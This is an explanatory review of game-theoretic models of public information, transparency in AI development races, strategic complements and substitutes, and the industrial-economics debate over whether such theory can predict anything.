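When the public signal's precision, α, is 1/8, people give the signal a third of the total weight, although its precision justifies only a ninth. Its errors therefore affect everyone's choices too much. People rely on the signal even more as it becomes more precise, but above 1/8 the benefit of better accuracy outweighs the harm from the extra reliance. In this model, more precise private signals always reduce the loss, and a more precise public signal always reduces it if people have no private signals.

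Morris and Shin advised officials not to publish more information when the private sector was already very well informed, unless they could be confident that what they published was very precise. *The Economist* covered the result in 2004 under the headline "It's not always good to talk".

Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite conclusion. More precise public information does harm only if the variance of its error is more than eight times that of a private signal. Eight is the minimum threshold, which rises to almost eleven at r = 5/8 or 7/8, and at r = 1/2 or below more precision never does harm. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any individual trader, and Svensson cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He therefore considered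 it cautious to assume that public and private information are equally precise, in which case more transparency always helps.

Svensson also compared publishing a signal with having no public information. Publishing is better when α is above (2r − 1)β, which is always less than β. In the table, this threshold is 1/2, where the loss returns to 1.

In a reply under the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that the precision threshold for publishing at all can be high. At r = 0.95, for example, a public signal must be at least 90 percent as precise as a private one for publishing it to be better than withholding it. This threshold is more relevant than the 1/8 bound when a central bank is deciding whether to publish something rather than how precise to make it.

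Morris and colleagues also questioned the assumption that signals have independent errors. A mistaken conventional wisdom could affect both private beliefs and the central bank's data. In their example with two people and r = 1/2, the bank has one reading that contains this shared error and a clean one that doesn't. If the shared error is twice as large in the bank's reading as in the private signals, publishing the best combination of both readings instead of the clean one alone halves the public signal's error variance but raises the loss from 0.347 to 0.389. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the shared error is equally large in both, in which case publishing the best combination reduces the loss to 0.2.

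Svensson's conclusion also depends on the central bank only publishing information. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) lets the bank also act on the economy directly, and reports that this considerably strengthens the case against disclosure.

### When people want to match each other more than society needs

The assumption that matching others has no value to society matters even more than the precision of the signals. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) explains why models in which people behave the same way can lead to opposite conclusions about the social value of public information, by comparing how strongly people respond to each other with how strongly they should.

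The equilibrium degree of coordination is how much a person's best choice rises when the average choice rises by one unit. In Morris and Shin's model, it is r. The socially optimal degree, written r* here, is the response that would lead people to use their information in the way that is best for the group, given that they cannot pool it.

Angeletos and Pavan find r*, the optimal degree of coordination, by comparing the harm from two kinds of error. Errors in the public signal move everyone in the same direction, which they call volatility. Errors in private signals move people apart, which they call dispersion. The value of r* is one minus the ratio of the harm from volatility to the harm from dispersion. In Morris and Shin's model the two are equally harmful, so r* is zero and any wish to match others is excessive.

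Suppose that people would make the best choices for the group if they all knew θ, so that the only problem is how they use imperfect signals. Applying Angeletos and Pavan's framework to signals like Morris and Shin's then gives two conditions:

- A more precise public signal can do harm only if 1 − r is less than half of 1 − r*.
- More precise private signals can do harm only if 1 − r is more than twice 1 − r*.

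With r* = 0, public information can do harm only if r is above 1/2, as Morris and Shin found. At r = 3/4, it can do harm only if r* is below 1/2. Public information can therefore help in one economy and do harm in another even if people respond to each other in exactly the same way in both, and an observer could not tell the two economies apart from behaviour alone.

When firms set prices, society may value coordination more than the individual firms do. In many business-cycle models, firms want to keep their prices close to their competitors', much as Morris and Shin's players want to match each other. But differences between prices also harm consumers, which raises r* above r. Public information about the economy can then be beneficial even though firms respond to it strongly.

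*Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2005), an earlier version of the paper, includes a model in which each investor earns more when others invest more. Investors ignore the benefit they bring to others and coordinate only half as much as would be optimal. In this model, better public information always raises welfare, even if it makes total investment more volatile.

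Both conditions can fail if people would make poor choices for the group even with perfect information. Better information moves them closer to those choices, which may be further from what is best for the group. For example, firms that learn more accurately when they have the power to raise prices may restrict output more effectively. Public and private information can then both do harm, even if r equals r*. Angeletos and Pavan conclude that a central bank's disclosures about changes in productivity may help, but that its disclosures about changes in market power may hurt. AI races also belong to this class, since rivals who know everything about each other may still take too much risk.

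## Is transparency between AI rivals dangerous?

An AI race may be another case where more knowledge leaves everyone worse off. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This isn't always true under their own formulas, and later models reverse the result under a wide range of assumptions. Part of the disagreement arises because "transparency" can mean openness about how capable rivals are, what they have built but not released, what their research has found, or how much effort they put into safety. These kinds of openness can have different effects.

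### When each team can see its rival's capability

Suppose two teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore tries to overtake only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

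The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest at which the runner-up won't challenge it, or full safety if its lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 makes the race perfectly safe, but a lead of 0.1 leaves a safety level of only 0.2. The runner-up loses, but it still limits the leader's safety by cutting its own to (1 − e)Δ/e. Their scores are then equal, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

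The overall risk is the average of 1 − Δ/e over all leads smaller than e, weighted by how likely each lead is. For two capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and μ, a lead of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ². If μ is at least e, the risk is therefore

e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

At an enmity of 0.5, the three information cases compare as follows:

| Capability range μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
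|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 1.67 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

Making private capabilities public lowers the risk by a quarter at μ = 1 but nearly doubles it at μ = 3, because the risk falls faster with μ when capabilities are private. In that case the danger comes from weak winners, and a weak team wins only if both teams are weak, which has a probability proportional to 1/μ². When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, whose probability falls only as 1/μ.

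When μ is at least 1 + e, the private-information formula derived earlier gives a risk of (1 + e)²/(3μ²) for two teams. Setting the two risks equal and multiplying by 3μ² gives 3eμ − e² = (1 + e)², so the crossing is at

μ = ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

The formula puts the crossing at 1.67 when enmity is 0.5. It holds up to an enmity of about 0.62. Above that, the crossing falls in the range where even the strongest teams cut corners under private information. At an enmity of 0.9, the crossing is at 1.44.

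The case for making capabilities public is stronger when enmity is low. At an enmity of 0.1, the crossing moves up to about 4.1, and at μ = 1 the risk is 0.39 with private information but only 0.10 with public information. When capabilities are private, a very weak team expects to lose unless it cuts corners on safety, so it gives up almost nothing by cutting them. Slightly stronger teams then cut their own safety to stay ahead of it, and the teams above them do the same. When capabilities are public, a runner-up that barely minds losing will not challenge a leader who is ahead by 0.1 or more.

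Armstrong and colleagues mention the exception in the body of their paper, where they suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it secret otherwise. They also find that having no information is always safest, but a team can hardly avoid learning something about its own abilities, so the practical choice is usually between private and public information.

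### When the better performer can lose

In Armstrong's model, the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the journal version of the 2022 paper that introduced decisiveness, let luck play a part. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, each equal to capability minus safety, the first wins with probability

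1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 in performance wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 99 percent at m = 50.

The effect is easiest to see when two states know that they are level. Each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The extra danger costs it ε/2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

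s = 2/(em),

or full safety if m is below 2/e. Level states take no precautions at all when m is infinite, but they quickly become more careful as m falls.

Adding luck at first makes little difference to the incentives of a state that doesn't know its rival's capability. That capability could be anywhere in a wide range, so a small cut in safety is unlikely to change the winner even when m is infinite and luck plays no part. As m falls, the risk therefore drops faster under public information than under private information, and eventually becomes lower.

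In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the lines cross at about m = 6. Solving for the public-information equilibrium with those values gives:

| Decisiveness m | Safety of level states | Overall risk, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.495 |

Under private information, the risk keeps rising with m towards its value in Armstrong's model, which is also 0.495 here. Public information is therefore riskier at m = 10 in this example, but the difference disappears again as m grows without limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise their result as public information being safer except when decisiveness is high. That exception depends on the other parameters. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, public information is safer even when m is infinite.

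Their condition for public information to be riskier at infinite m appears to contain a misprint, in both the working paper and the journal version. It has (1 + e)³ where the derivation above gives (1 + e)². At an enmity of 0.5, the cube would put the crossing at 2.42, but public information is already riskier there, with a risk of 0.19 compared with 0.13 for private information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Overall safety is γ times the winner's safety plus 1 − γ times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1. Lowering γ raises the risk in all three information cases, because each state benefits less from its own care. With no information and infinite m, the risk in their example rises from 0.20 when only the winner's safety counts to 0.56 when both count equally.

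They conclude that disclosure is most useful for new technologies, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off, and most dangerous near the end of a race. This advice is difficult to follow because m is hard to measure and rivals may disagree about it. A government that judged AI progress to be unpredictable could favour disclosure while its rival was convinced that a little more effort would win.

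### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases. They use the missile race of the 1950s as the case where the gap between rivals is large and information is private. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But in their model a state relaxes when it discovers a large lead, whereas the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead and kept building, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

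Their example of a small public gap is the space race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States prioritised its delayed satellite programme and put a satellite into orbit four months later. Their example of a small private gap is South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not set off a race. This is an odd example of a small gap, since both superpowers were far ahead of South Africa. For a large public gap, they point to the many states that accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those states also received civilian technology and feared retaliation, so they may have held back for reasons other than knowing they were behind.

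The Manhattan Project is their evidence on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily and became more secretive. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one, which fits the idea that information about a distant rival can prevent a race. Yet the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war. These cases make the mechanisms plausible, but most of them concern how fast states built weapons or rockets and provide little evidence of how much safety the states gave up.

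### Progress that stays hidden until release

The models above concern what rivals know before they make a single choice. If rivals can keep responding to each other, information also lets them detect when one of them breaks an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study what happens to pacing, the strategy of advancing no faster than safety does, when new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment.

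A firm that secretly races during this lag builds a lead before its rival can react. Even if the rival then races too, the cheater keeps its lead and earns more from it until a disaster occurs. If the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the lag is. At intermediate hazards, it can last only if the lag is short enough. At high hazards, it can last with any lag, because even an undetected lead isn't worth the danger.

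As an illustration, suppose that racing at full speed makes a firm's profit grow by 40 percent a year, and that a racing rival makes it shrink by 30 percent. Safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. With a constant hazard whenever capabilities exceed the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
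|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 6% | 4 months |
| 10% | 22 months |
| 15% | 4.6 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In their model, a firm only needs to learn whether its rival has exceeded the agreed pace, so the evaluator would not have to reveal how the rival's systems work. This transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The model assumes that hidden systems pose no danger before deployment. If they do, a long lag is worse than the table suggests.

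Faster detection can also do harm before it does good. In the version of *Racing to Ruin* where a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that the other may be a type that never stops. In one example, a firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The equilibria then depend on the average delay, in the model's units of time:

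- When the delay is above about 2.3, it is an equilibrium for willing firms to stop together at once, though racing for ever is another.
- Between about 0.6 and 2.3, firms race for ever in every equilibrium.
- Below about 0.6, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium.

When detection is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped risks disaster for a long time, so it may as well stop at the agreed moment. Somewhat faster detection shortens that wait, and the agreement collapses because each firm would rather see the other stop first. When detection is faster still, a firm can accept stopping first because a willing rival will soon notice and follow. An agreement to improve monitoring could therefore backfire if it improved monitoring only a little.

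### Publishing research findings

A laboratory can reveal its capabilities and still keep its methods secret. Gan considers what would happen if every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. All laboratories would then share the same frontier and reach each milestone together.

In Gan's model, publication removes both reasons why racing laboratories go too fast. No laboratory can get ahead, so speed doesn't improve its chance of winning the commercial prize. Each laboratory also takes the full hazard into account. If one of n laboratories does slightly more research, the shared frontier moves 1/n as far as it would if they all did. The time saved and the hazard added are both divided by n, so n doesn't affect how they compare. The laboratories slow down until one more month of delay removes only 0.25 percent of the hazard, which is the discount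 rate. Three racing laboratories stop slowing down at 8.3 percent.

A common rule would set that pace, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent. If laboratories kept separate frontiers but speed no longer affected who won the prize, the probability would be 12 percent, so most of the reduction comes from ending the contest for the prize.

Gan gives three reasons why publication would achieve less in practice. First, if findings come out after a lag, the publishing laboratory has a head start. With Gan's numbers, a six-month head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by nearly 1.6. Second, laboratories may keep some research private, which again gives them a reason to speed up. Third, Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, which can read what domestic laboratories publish. A foreign laboratory that used those findings without publishing its own could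 get ahead, and the race would resume.

The result also depends on the assumption that a fixed number of laboratories share a prize of fixed size. Publishing every method might let new companies enter, or reduce what any laboratory can earn. A smaller prize would make the race less intense, but new entrants could add to the danger, and some of them might not publish their methods.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, expected publication to have the opposite effect. Openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A leader might then lose its lead if it used any safety method that causes delay. The two arguments are compatible if openness is a matter of degree. Partial openness can bring rivals closer while leaving each able to pull ahead, which is when Armstrong's leader takes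 the greatest risks. In Gan's ideal case, nobody can pull ahead. A policy that moved laboratories halfway from secrecy to full publication might therefore produce the tighter race that Bostrom feared.

### Openness about safety

Bostrom considered openness about safety measures plausibly beneficial for both present and future generations. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research could also advance capabilities, or help one rival more than another. For instance, a method that makes a system more reliable may also make it ready to deploy sooner.

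Laboratories can avoid much of this problem by revealing how much effort they put into safety without revealing their findings. Gan treats monitoring the computing a laboratory uses for safety as a separate policy from publication, and this monitoring does not put laboratories on a shared frontier. The White House Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn little from the audits about each other's precautions.

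If rivals could see each other's precautions, they could respond to caution by being cautious themselves, but they could also copy recklessness, as players tended to do in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population that tends to imitate successful strategies. When an unsafe winner's risk of losing everything could reach 90 percent, the most common strategy was to start safely and then respond to the rival's last choice. When the maximum risk was 60 percent, the most common strategy was to start unsafely and then respond in the same way, and when it was 10 percent, the most common strategy was always to be unsafe. Visible safety choices may therefore support caution only when the danger is great enough for players to start safely. Every pair of players in the experiment could see each other's choices, so it cannot show whether hiding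 them would have been better or worse.

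## Why signs flip: how rivals respond to each other

Making caution visible is useful if rivals copy it and harmful if they take advantage of it. Many of the reversals described so far similarly depend on whether rivals do more or less of something when one player does more of it. Their responses can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect that a change would have on each player alone.

### The direct effect and the response

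Suppose n identical players each choose an amount x of some action, such as speed or safety, and then a parameter changes slightly. The direct effect, D, is how far one player's best response would move if its rivals stayed where they were. But the rivals move too. Let ρ be the slope of the best response to one rival, meaning how much a player changes its own x when one rival raises x by one unit. The slope is positive for strategic complements and negative for strategic substitutes. If every player ends up changing by Δx, each is responding to n − 1 such changes, so

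Δx = D + (n − 1)ρΔx,

which gives

Δx = D/(1 − (n − 1)ρ).

With two players and a slope of 0.5, the players' responses to each other double the direct effect. With four players, a slope of only 0.3 multiplies it by ten. With two players and a slope of −0.5, the responses reduce the direct effect to two thirds of its original size.

The two-team example from the first section illustrates the formula. Suppose better relations lower enmity from 1 to 0.9, with a capability range of 1. If its rival stayed at a safety level of 0.5, a team would raise its own from 0.5 to 0.533, so D is 0.033. The slope over this range is 0.4, so each team's safety level rises by 0.033/(1 − 0.4), or 0.056. The new level, 0.556, matches the earlier formula, μ/(en). Two fifths of the increase comes from the teams' responses to each other.

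Adding a rival can make the existing players do more or less. If they care only about how much their rivals do in total, a newcomer who does x directly changes what each of them does by ρx, where ρ is the slope of their best response. Each player therefore does more if the slope is positive and less if it is negative. This is why a third firm makes the other two try harder in Lee and Wilde's patent race, where best responses slope up, but not in Loury's, where they slope down.

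If a parameter affects all players equally and the slope is negative, responses weaken the direct effect but can't reverse it. They can reverse it for one player if the direct effects differ. With two players, the first one's change is

Δx₁ = (D₁ + ρD₂)/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose the slope is −0.5, and a subsidy would raise the first firm's speed by 1 and the second's by 3 if neither responded to the other. Once they do respond, the second firm speeds up by 3.33 and the first slows down by 0.67, even though the subsidy encourages both to go faster.

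### What complements guarantee

The formula requires identical players, small changes and a known slope. With strategic complements, economists can predict the direction of a change without any of these conditions. The theory began with Donald Topkis's work in the 1970s. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proves the version used here.

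Let uᵢ be player i's payoff, xᵢ its action and t a parameter. Suppose that for every player i and every rival j,

∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 and ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂t ≥ 0.

In words, a player gains more from raising its action, or at least no less, when a rival does more and when t is higher. If players choose several things at once, each player's own choices must also reinforce one another. Economists call a game with these complementarities supermodular. Apart from mild technical conditions, nothing else is needed to show that the game has a lowest equilibrium, L(t), and a highest one, H(t), and that for any t′ above t,

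L(t′) ≥ L(t) and H(t′) ≥ H(t).

The proof starts at the highest equilibrium and raises t to t′. Every player then wants to do at least as much as before. When some do more, the others want to do more too, so actions can only move up until they settle at a new equilibrium. The highest equilibrium at t′ must be at least as high as that one. The other half follows from the same argument in reverse, starting at the lowest equilibrium at t′ and lowering the parameter to t.

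The argument depends only on the direction in which incentives move, not on the shape of the payoff functions, so it also works when players choose from a short list of actions and derivatives don't exist. In the stag hunt described earlier, the gain from choosing safety over racing is 4 − T if the rival is safe and −2 if the rival races. For any T below 6, the gain is larger when the rival is safe, so the game is supermodular. Raising the temptation T from 3 to 5 lowers the highest equilibrium from mutual safety to mutual racing, while the lowest remains mutual racing.

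Equilibria between the highest and the lowest can move the wrong way. The stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which each player randomizes and is safe with probability 2/(6 − T). Raising T from 1 to 3 raises this probability from 40 to 67 percent, so more temptation seems to produce more safety. But this equilibrium is unstable, because a player who is slightly more confident that its rival will be safe does better by always being safe. The slope formula gives similarly perverse answers when (n − 1)ρ is above 1. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) report in their survey, *Strategic complementarity in games*, that equilibria that move against the parameter are generally unstable. If players start at any equilibrium and keep adjusting to each other after t rises, they end up at one at least as high.

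Where rivals end up still depends on where they start. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) identifies the lowest and highest equilibria that players can reach from a given starting point. For rivals who are already racing, a better equilibrium may exist that small adjustments will never reach. Milgrom and Roberts show that if each player benefits when the others do more, all of them prefer the highest equilibrium. In that case, if the action is safety, a model that reports only the safest equilibrium is also reporting the one players like best.

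Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon weakened the conditions in 1994. Their single-crossing property requires only that if a player gains by raising its action when rivals do little, it also gains when they do more. The gain may shrink, as long as it doesn't become a loss. Vives and Vravosinos note that this weaker property can fail when payoffs are added. Race models often average payoffs over several outcomes, so a modeller would have to check the property again for the average.

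What a model treats as an action also matters. Milgrom and Roberts describe an arms race that is supermodular if each country chooses its stock of weapons in each period, but not if it chooses how much to invest. A larger stock this year makes it cheaper to have a larger stock next year, while heavy investment this year can reduce the need to invest next year.

### What is lost with substitutes

With substitutes, a change in a parameter may make every player want to do more, but once some do more, the others want to do less.

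When only two firms compete and their speeds are substitutes, we can still apply the theorem if we measure the first firm by its speed and the second by its slowness, which turns the game into one of complements. If a change favours speed for the first firm only, the theorem predicts that the first speeds up and the second slows down. It makes no prediction when a change favours speed for both, because the change then pushes the two measures in opposite directions. The method also fails with three firms, because the third can't be measured in the opposite way to both of the others.

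Acemoglu and Jensen (2013), in *Aggregate comparative statics*, recover part of the theory for games in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action and an aggregate, such as the sum of everyone's actions. If actions are substitutes, a change that favours one player raises that player's action and lowers the total of the others. Entry also lowers the existing players' total, but the total including the entrant can rise or fall. With additional conditions on payoffs, they show that entry raises the overall total, as does any change that increases some players' marginal gain from doing more and lowers nobody's. Without such conditions, a change that encourages a player to do more can make it do less.

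Contests are generally games of neither complements nor substitutes. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of total effort. A firm whose rival spends A does best to spend 10√A − A:

| Rival's effort | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 16 |

When a rival gets stronger, a firm that is ahead tries harder because its lead is in danger, and a firm that is behind reduces its effort because more of it would be wasted. With more than two firms, a firm counts as ahead, or "dominant", if it is more likely to win than all the others combined. No firm is dominant in a race among several similar firms. Acemoglu and Jensen prove that under fairly general conditions, stronger competition raises total effort, while each firm's response depends on whether it is dominant.

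### Why the same commitment can help or harm

The slope also determines whether a firm gains by committing in advance. Suppose two firms with no costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm can commit to producing 6, its rival cuts back to 3, and the committed firm earns 18.

Suppose instead that the firms choose prices, and each sells 12 units minus its own price plus its rival's. In equilibrium, both charge 12 and earn 144. If the first firm commits to a price of 10, its rival cuts its price to 11, and the first firm's profit falls to 130. If it commits to 14, its rival charges 13, and the first firm's profit rises to 154. The slope of the rival's response is −0.5 in the first market and +0.5 in the second, so committing to compete harder raises the firm's profit in the first market and lowers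 it in the second.

In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow and colleagues used this distinction to show how a firm's actions in one market can help or hurt it in another. If selling more in one market lowers a firm's costs in a second, the firm will compete harder in the second. Its rivals there will then compete less hard if products are strategic substitutes, and harder if they are strategic complements. Previous studies had emphasised that firms build excess capacity to keep potential entrants out. But in an earlier version of the article, Bulow and colleagues found that firms competing in strategic complements invest too little in fixed costs, because they are concerned with how established competitors will respond.

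In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole named four strategies, and economists still use the names. A "top dog" invests heavily to look tough, so that its rivals back off. A "puppy dog" stays small because looking tough would provoke its rivals. In *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a "fat cat" makes a commitment that softens it, and its rivals soften in response. A firm with a "lean and hungry look" avoids such a commitment because its rivals would become tougher.

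The puppy dog and fat cat strategies both depend on strategic complements, meaning that when one rival holds back, the others have more reason to hold back too. A laboratory that holds back in the hope that others will follow depends on the same condition.

### One laboratory's restraint

In Gan's model, whether rivals follow depends on the prize. Suppose one of N racing laboratories commits to a little less capability research. Each rival's chance of winning, p, then rises. For a rival, arriving a month earlier improves its odds of the prize, which raises its expected payoff by the fraction

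κΠp(1 − p)/(B + Πp).

Π is the prize, B is what the laboratory's business is worth without the prize, and κ is the effect of a head start, as before. A higher p gives the rival a reason to slow down, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But while p is below one half, a higher p also gives the rival a reason to speed up, because a month's head start adds more to the rival's chance of winning.

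Differentiating the fraction and setting p to 1/N gives Gan's condition. Near a symmetric equilibrium, rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With a prize three times the value of the other business and κ = 0.075, the results are:

| Laboratories | N(N − 2) | Gain from a month at equal odds | Gain if p rises by 5 points | Rivals' first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
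| Two | 0 | 2.25% | 2.10% | Slow down |
| Three | 3 | 2.50% | 2.47% | None |
| Four | 8 | 2.41% | 2.49% | Would speed up |

The gain is greatest when p is one third. With three laboratories, p starts at exactly one third, so a tiny amount of restraint by one has no effect on the others. With four laboratories, the others would respond by speeding up, but they have no spare computing power. A smaller prize avoids that limit. If the prize is worth only as much as the other business (Π/B = 1, well below 3), three laboratories use 8.4 percent of their computing power for research. A little restraint by one of them would then make the other two speed up.

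A large change can make rivals respond even where a tiny one does not. In the three-laboratory baseline, suppose one laboratory cuts its research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the best level for a common rule. Its rivals are then almost in a two-way contest, and they slow from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Gan's formulas give 61 percent if the rivals do not respond, so their response accounts for 4 of the 18 percentage points.

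The 18-point reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule at the same level would achieve. Restraint also lowers the chance that the laboratory trying it wins the prize, from a third to about 1 percent. More moderate restraint by one laboratory also achieves less than a common rule. If one laboratory goes down to 10 percent, the others slow only to 46 percent, and the probability is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three go down to 10 percent.

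These numbers depend on assumed values of Π and B, and a laboratory's rivals may judge the prize differently. In ordinary markets, economists can estimate from data how firms respond to their rivals. Vives and Vravosinos cite a study of Belgian manufacturers in which large firms responded strongly to competitors' prices and small firms did not respond at all. A single slope may therefore not describe every firm, even within one industry. A similar study of AI laboratories would need to separate responses to rivals from responses to news that reached them all at once, such as a cheaper chip.

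### From actions to risk

Monotone comparative statics, as economists call this body of theory, predicts what players do. The effect on risk requires another step. If R is the probability of disaster, a small increase in a parameter t changes it by

R_t + R_x · D/(1 − (n − 1)ρ),

where R_t is the change in risk if everyone behaves as before, and R_x is the change in risk when everyone does a little more of the action.

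Any of these terms can cause a reversal. The two patent races differ in ρ. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the D of extra resources changes sign at the critical number of firms. With risk compensation, R_t is negative and the behavioural term is positive.

Delay lowers risk by giving safety knowledge time to build up and raises it by prolonging exposure to dangerous systems, so the sign of R_x depends on which effect is larger. In Gan's baseline, when laboratories race at a research share of 50 percent, a month of delay removes 0.108 of cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff) through the first effect and adds 0.026 through the second. If the takeoff at full speed lasted nine months instead of 18, with the same total danger, the figures would be 0.110 and 0.064, and the net benefit of delay would be little more than half as large. Where delay only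 prolongs the danger, complements increase the risk further, because each laboratory that slows down leads others to slow down too.

In some models, knowing the sign of R_x and how every player's action changes isn't enough to tell whether risk rises or falls. When more teams join the race in Armstrong's model, each team can become less careful while the overall risk falls, because a larger field produces a more capable winner.

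The formula describes small movements around an equilibrium, so it also fails at a point that is not one. With a nine-month takeoff, Gan can choose κ so that a research share of 50 percent satisfies the first-order condition, but that share is then the worst nearby choice, not the best. A laboratory whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing as fast as it could. So 50 percent is not an equilibrium, even though the formula still gives a slope there.

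## When a theory can produce any result: the critique from industrial economics

Whether one laboratory's restraint spreads to its rivals can depend on a slope or a payoff that no outsider can measure. Economists who study industries had the same problem in the 1980s, when their models disagreed about patent races and many other topics. They argued about whether a theory that can explain any outcome explains anything. One of them, John Sutton, found a way to get definite predictions from models that contradict each other.

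### How game theory replaced the older methods

From the 1930s, Edward Mason of Harvard and his students wrote detailed studies of single industries, such as aluminium and cigarettes. By 1957 Mason had admitted that these studies had produced few general rules, according to *On a Level with Dentists?* (Schmalensee, 2012), a history of the field. Joe Bain instead compared industries, and in a 1956 study of 20 of them he found high profits where it was hard for new firms to enter, particularly if a few firms made most of the sales. Many economists read such patterns as signs of collusion. But Harold Demsetz pointed out in 1973 that a firm with unusually low costs will grow large and earn high profits without colluding with anyone.

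Game theory offered a more rigorous way to study competition among a few firms, because economists had to state who moves when and what each firm knows. By 1989 it dominated industrial economics. When Sam Peltzman reviewed the first two volumes of the field's handbook in 1991, he classified 78 percent of their pages as theory.

### The charge: a theory that excludes nothing

The critics' first premise was that small details of a model can determine its outcome. In the market described earlier, two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the firms choose how much to produce, the price is 4, but if they sell identical goods and choose prices, each undercuts the other until the price is 0. *Oligopoly made simple* (2007) treats these as the two basic models of competition between a few firms.

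If the same firms set prices every month, they can also keep the price at 6, the monopoly price. Each then earns 18 a month. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival earns almost 36 once, and nothing afterwards if the rival retaliates by charging 0 for ever. A firm therefore gains nothing by undercutting if it values profit next month at least half as much as the same profit this month. Under that condition, the firms can sustain any other price between 0 and 6 in the same way. Economists call such results folk theorems.

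The second premise was that outsiders often cannot observe the details that matter. Schmalensee's examples include whether firms move at the same time or in turn, and how they revise their beliefs after a rival does something unexpected. Company records may show the order of moves, but they can hardly show how firms revised their beliefs.

If both premises hold, an economist can find a model to fit almost any behaviour, and no behaviour counts as evidence against the theory. Fisher (1989), in *Games Economists Play*, complained that the new models showed what could happen, whereas a useful theory should show what must happen. Sutton (1990), in *Explaining everything, explaining nothing?*, asked what the models exclude. Peltzman described the handbook's theory chapters as an "almost interminable series of special cases".

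Menezes and Quiggin (2007), in *Can game theory be saved?*, later made the most general version of this critique. They argue that any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure for itself is a Nash equilibrium of some suitably chosen game.

### Shapiro's reply

*The Theory of Business Strategy* (Shapiro 1989), published in the same journal issue as Fisher's article, defended the new models as a catalogue of strategic moves, such as building capacity early or controlling what rivals know. In a survey from the same year, which Schmalensee quotes, Shapiro compared the models to a bag of tools. An analyst who knows the basic facts about an industry can use them to work out which strategic considerations apply there. On this view, having many models is an advantage because industries differ.

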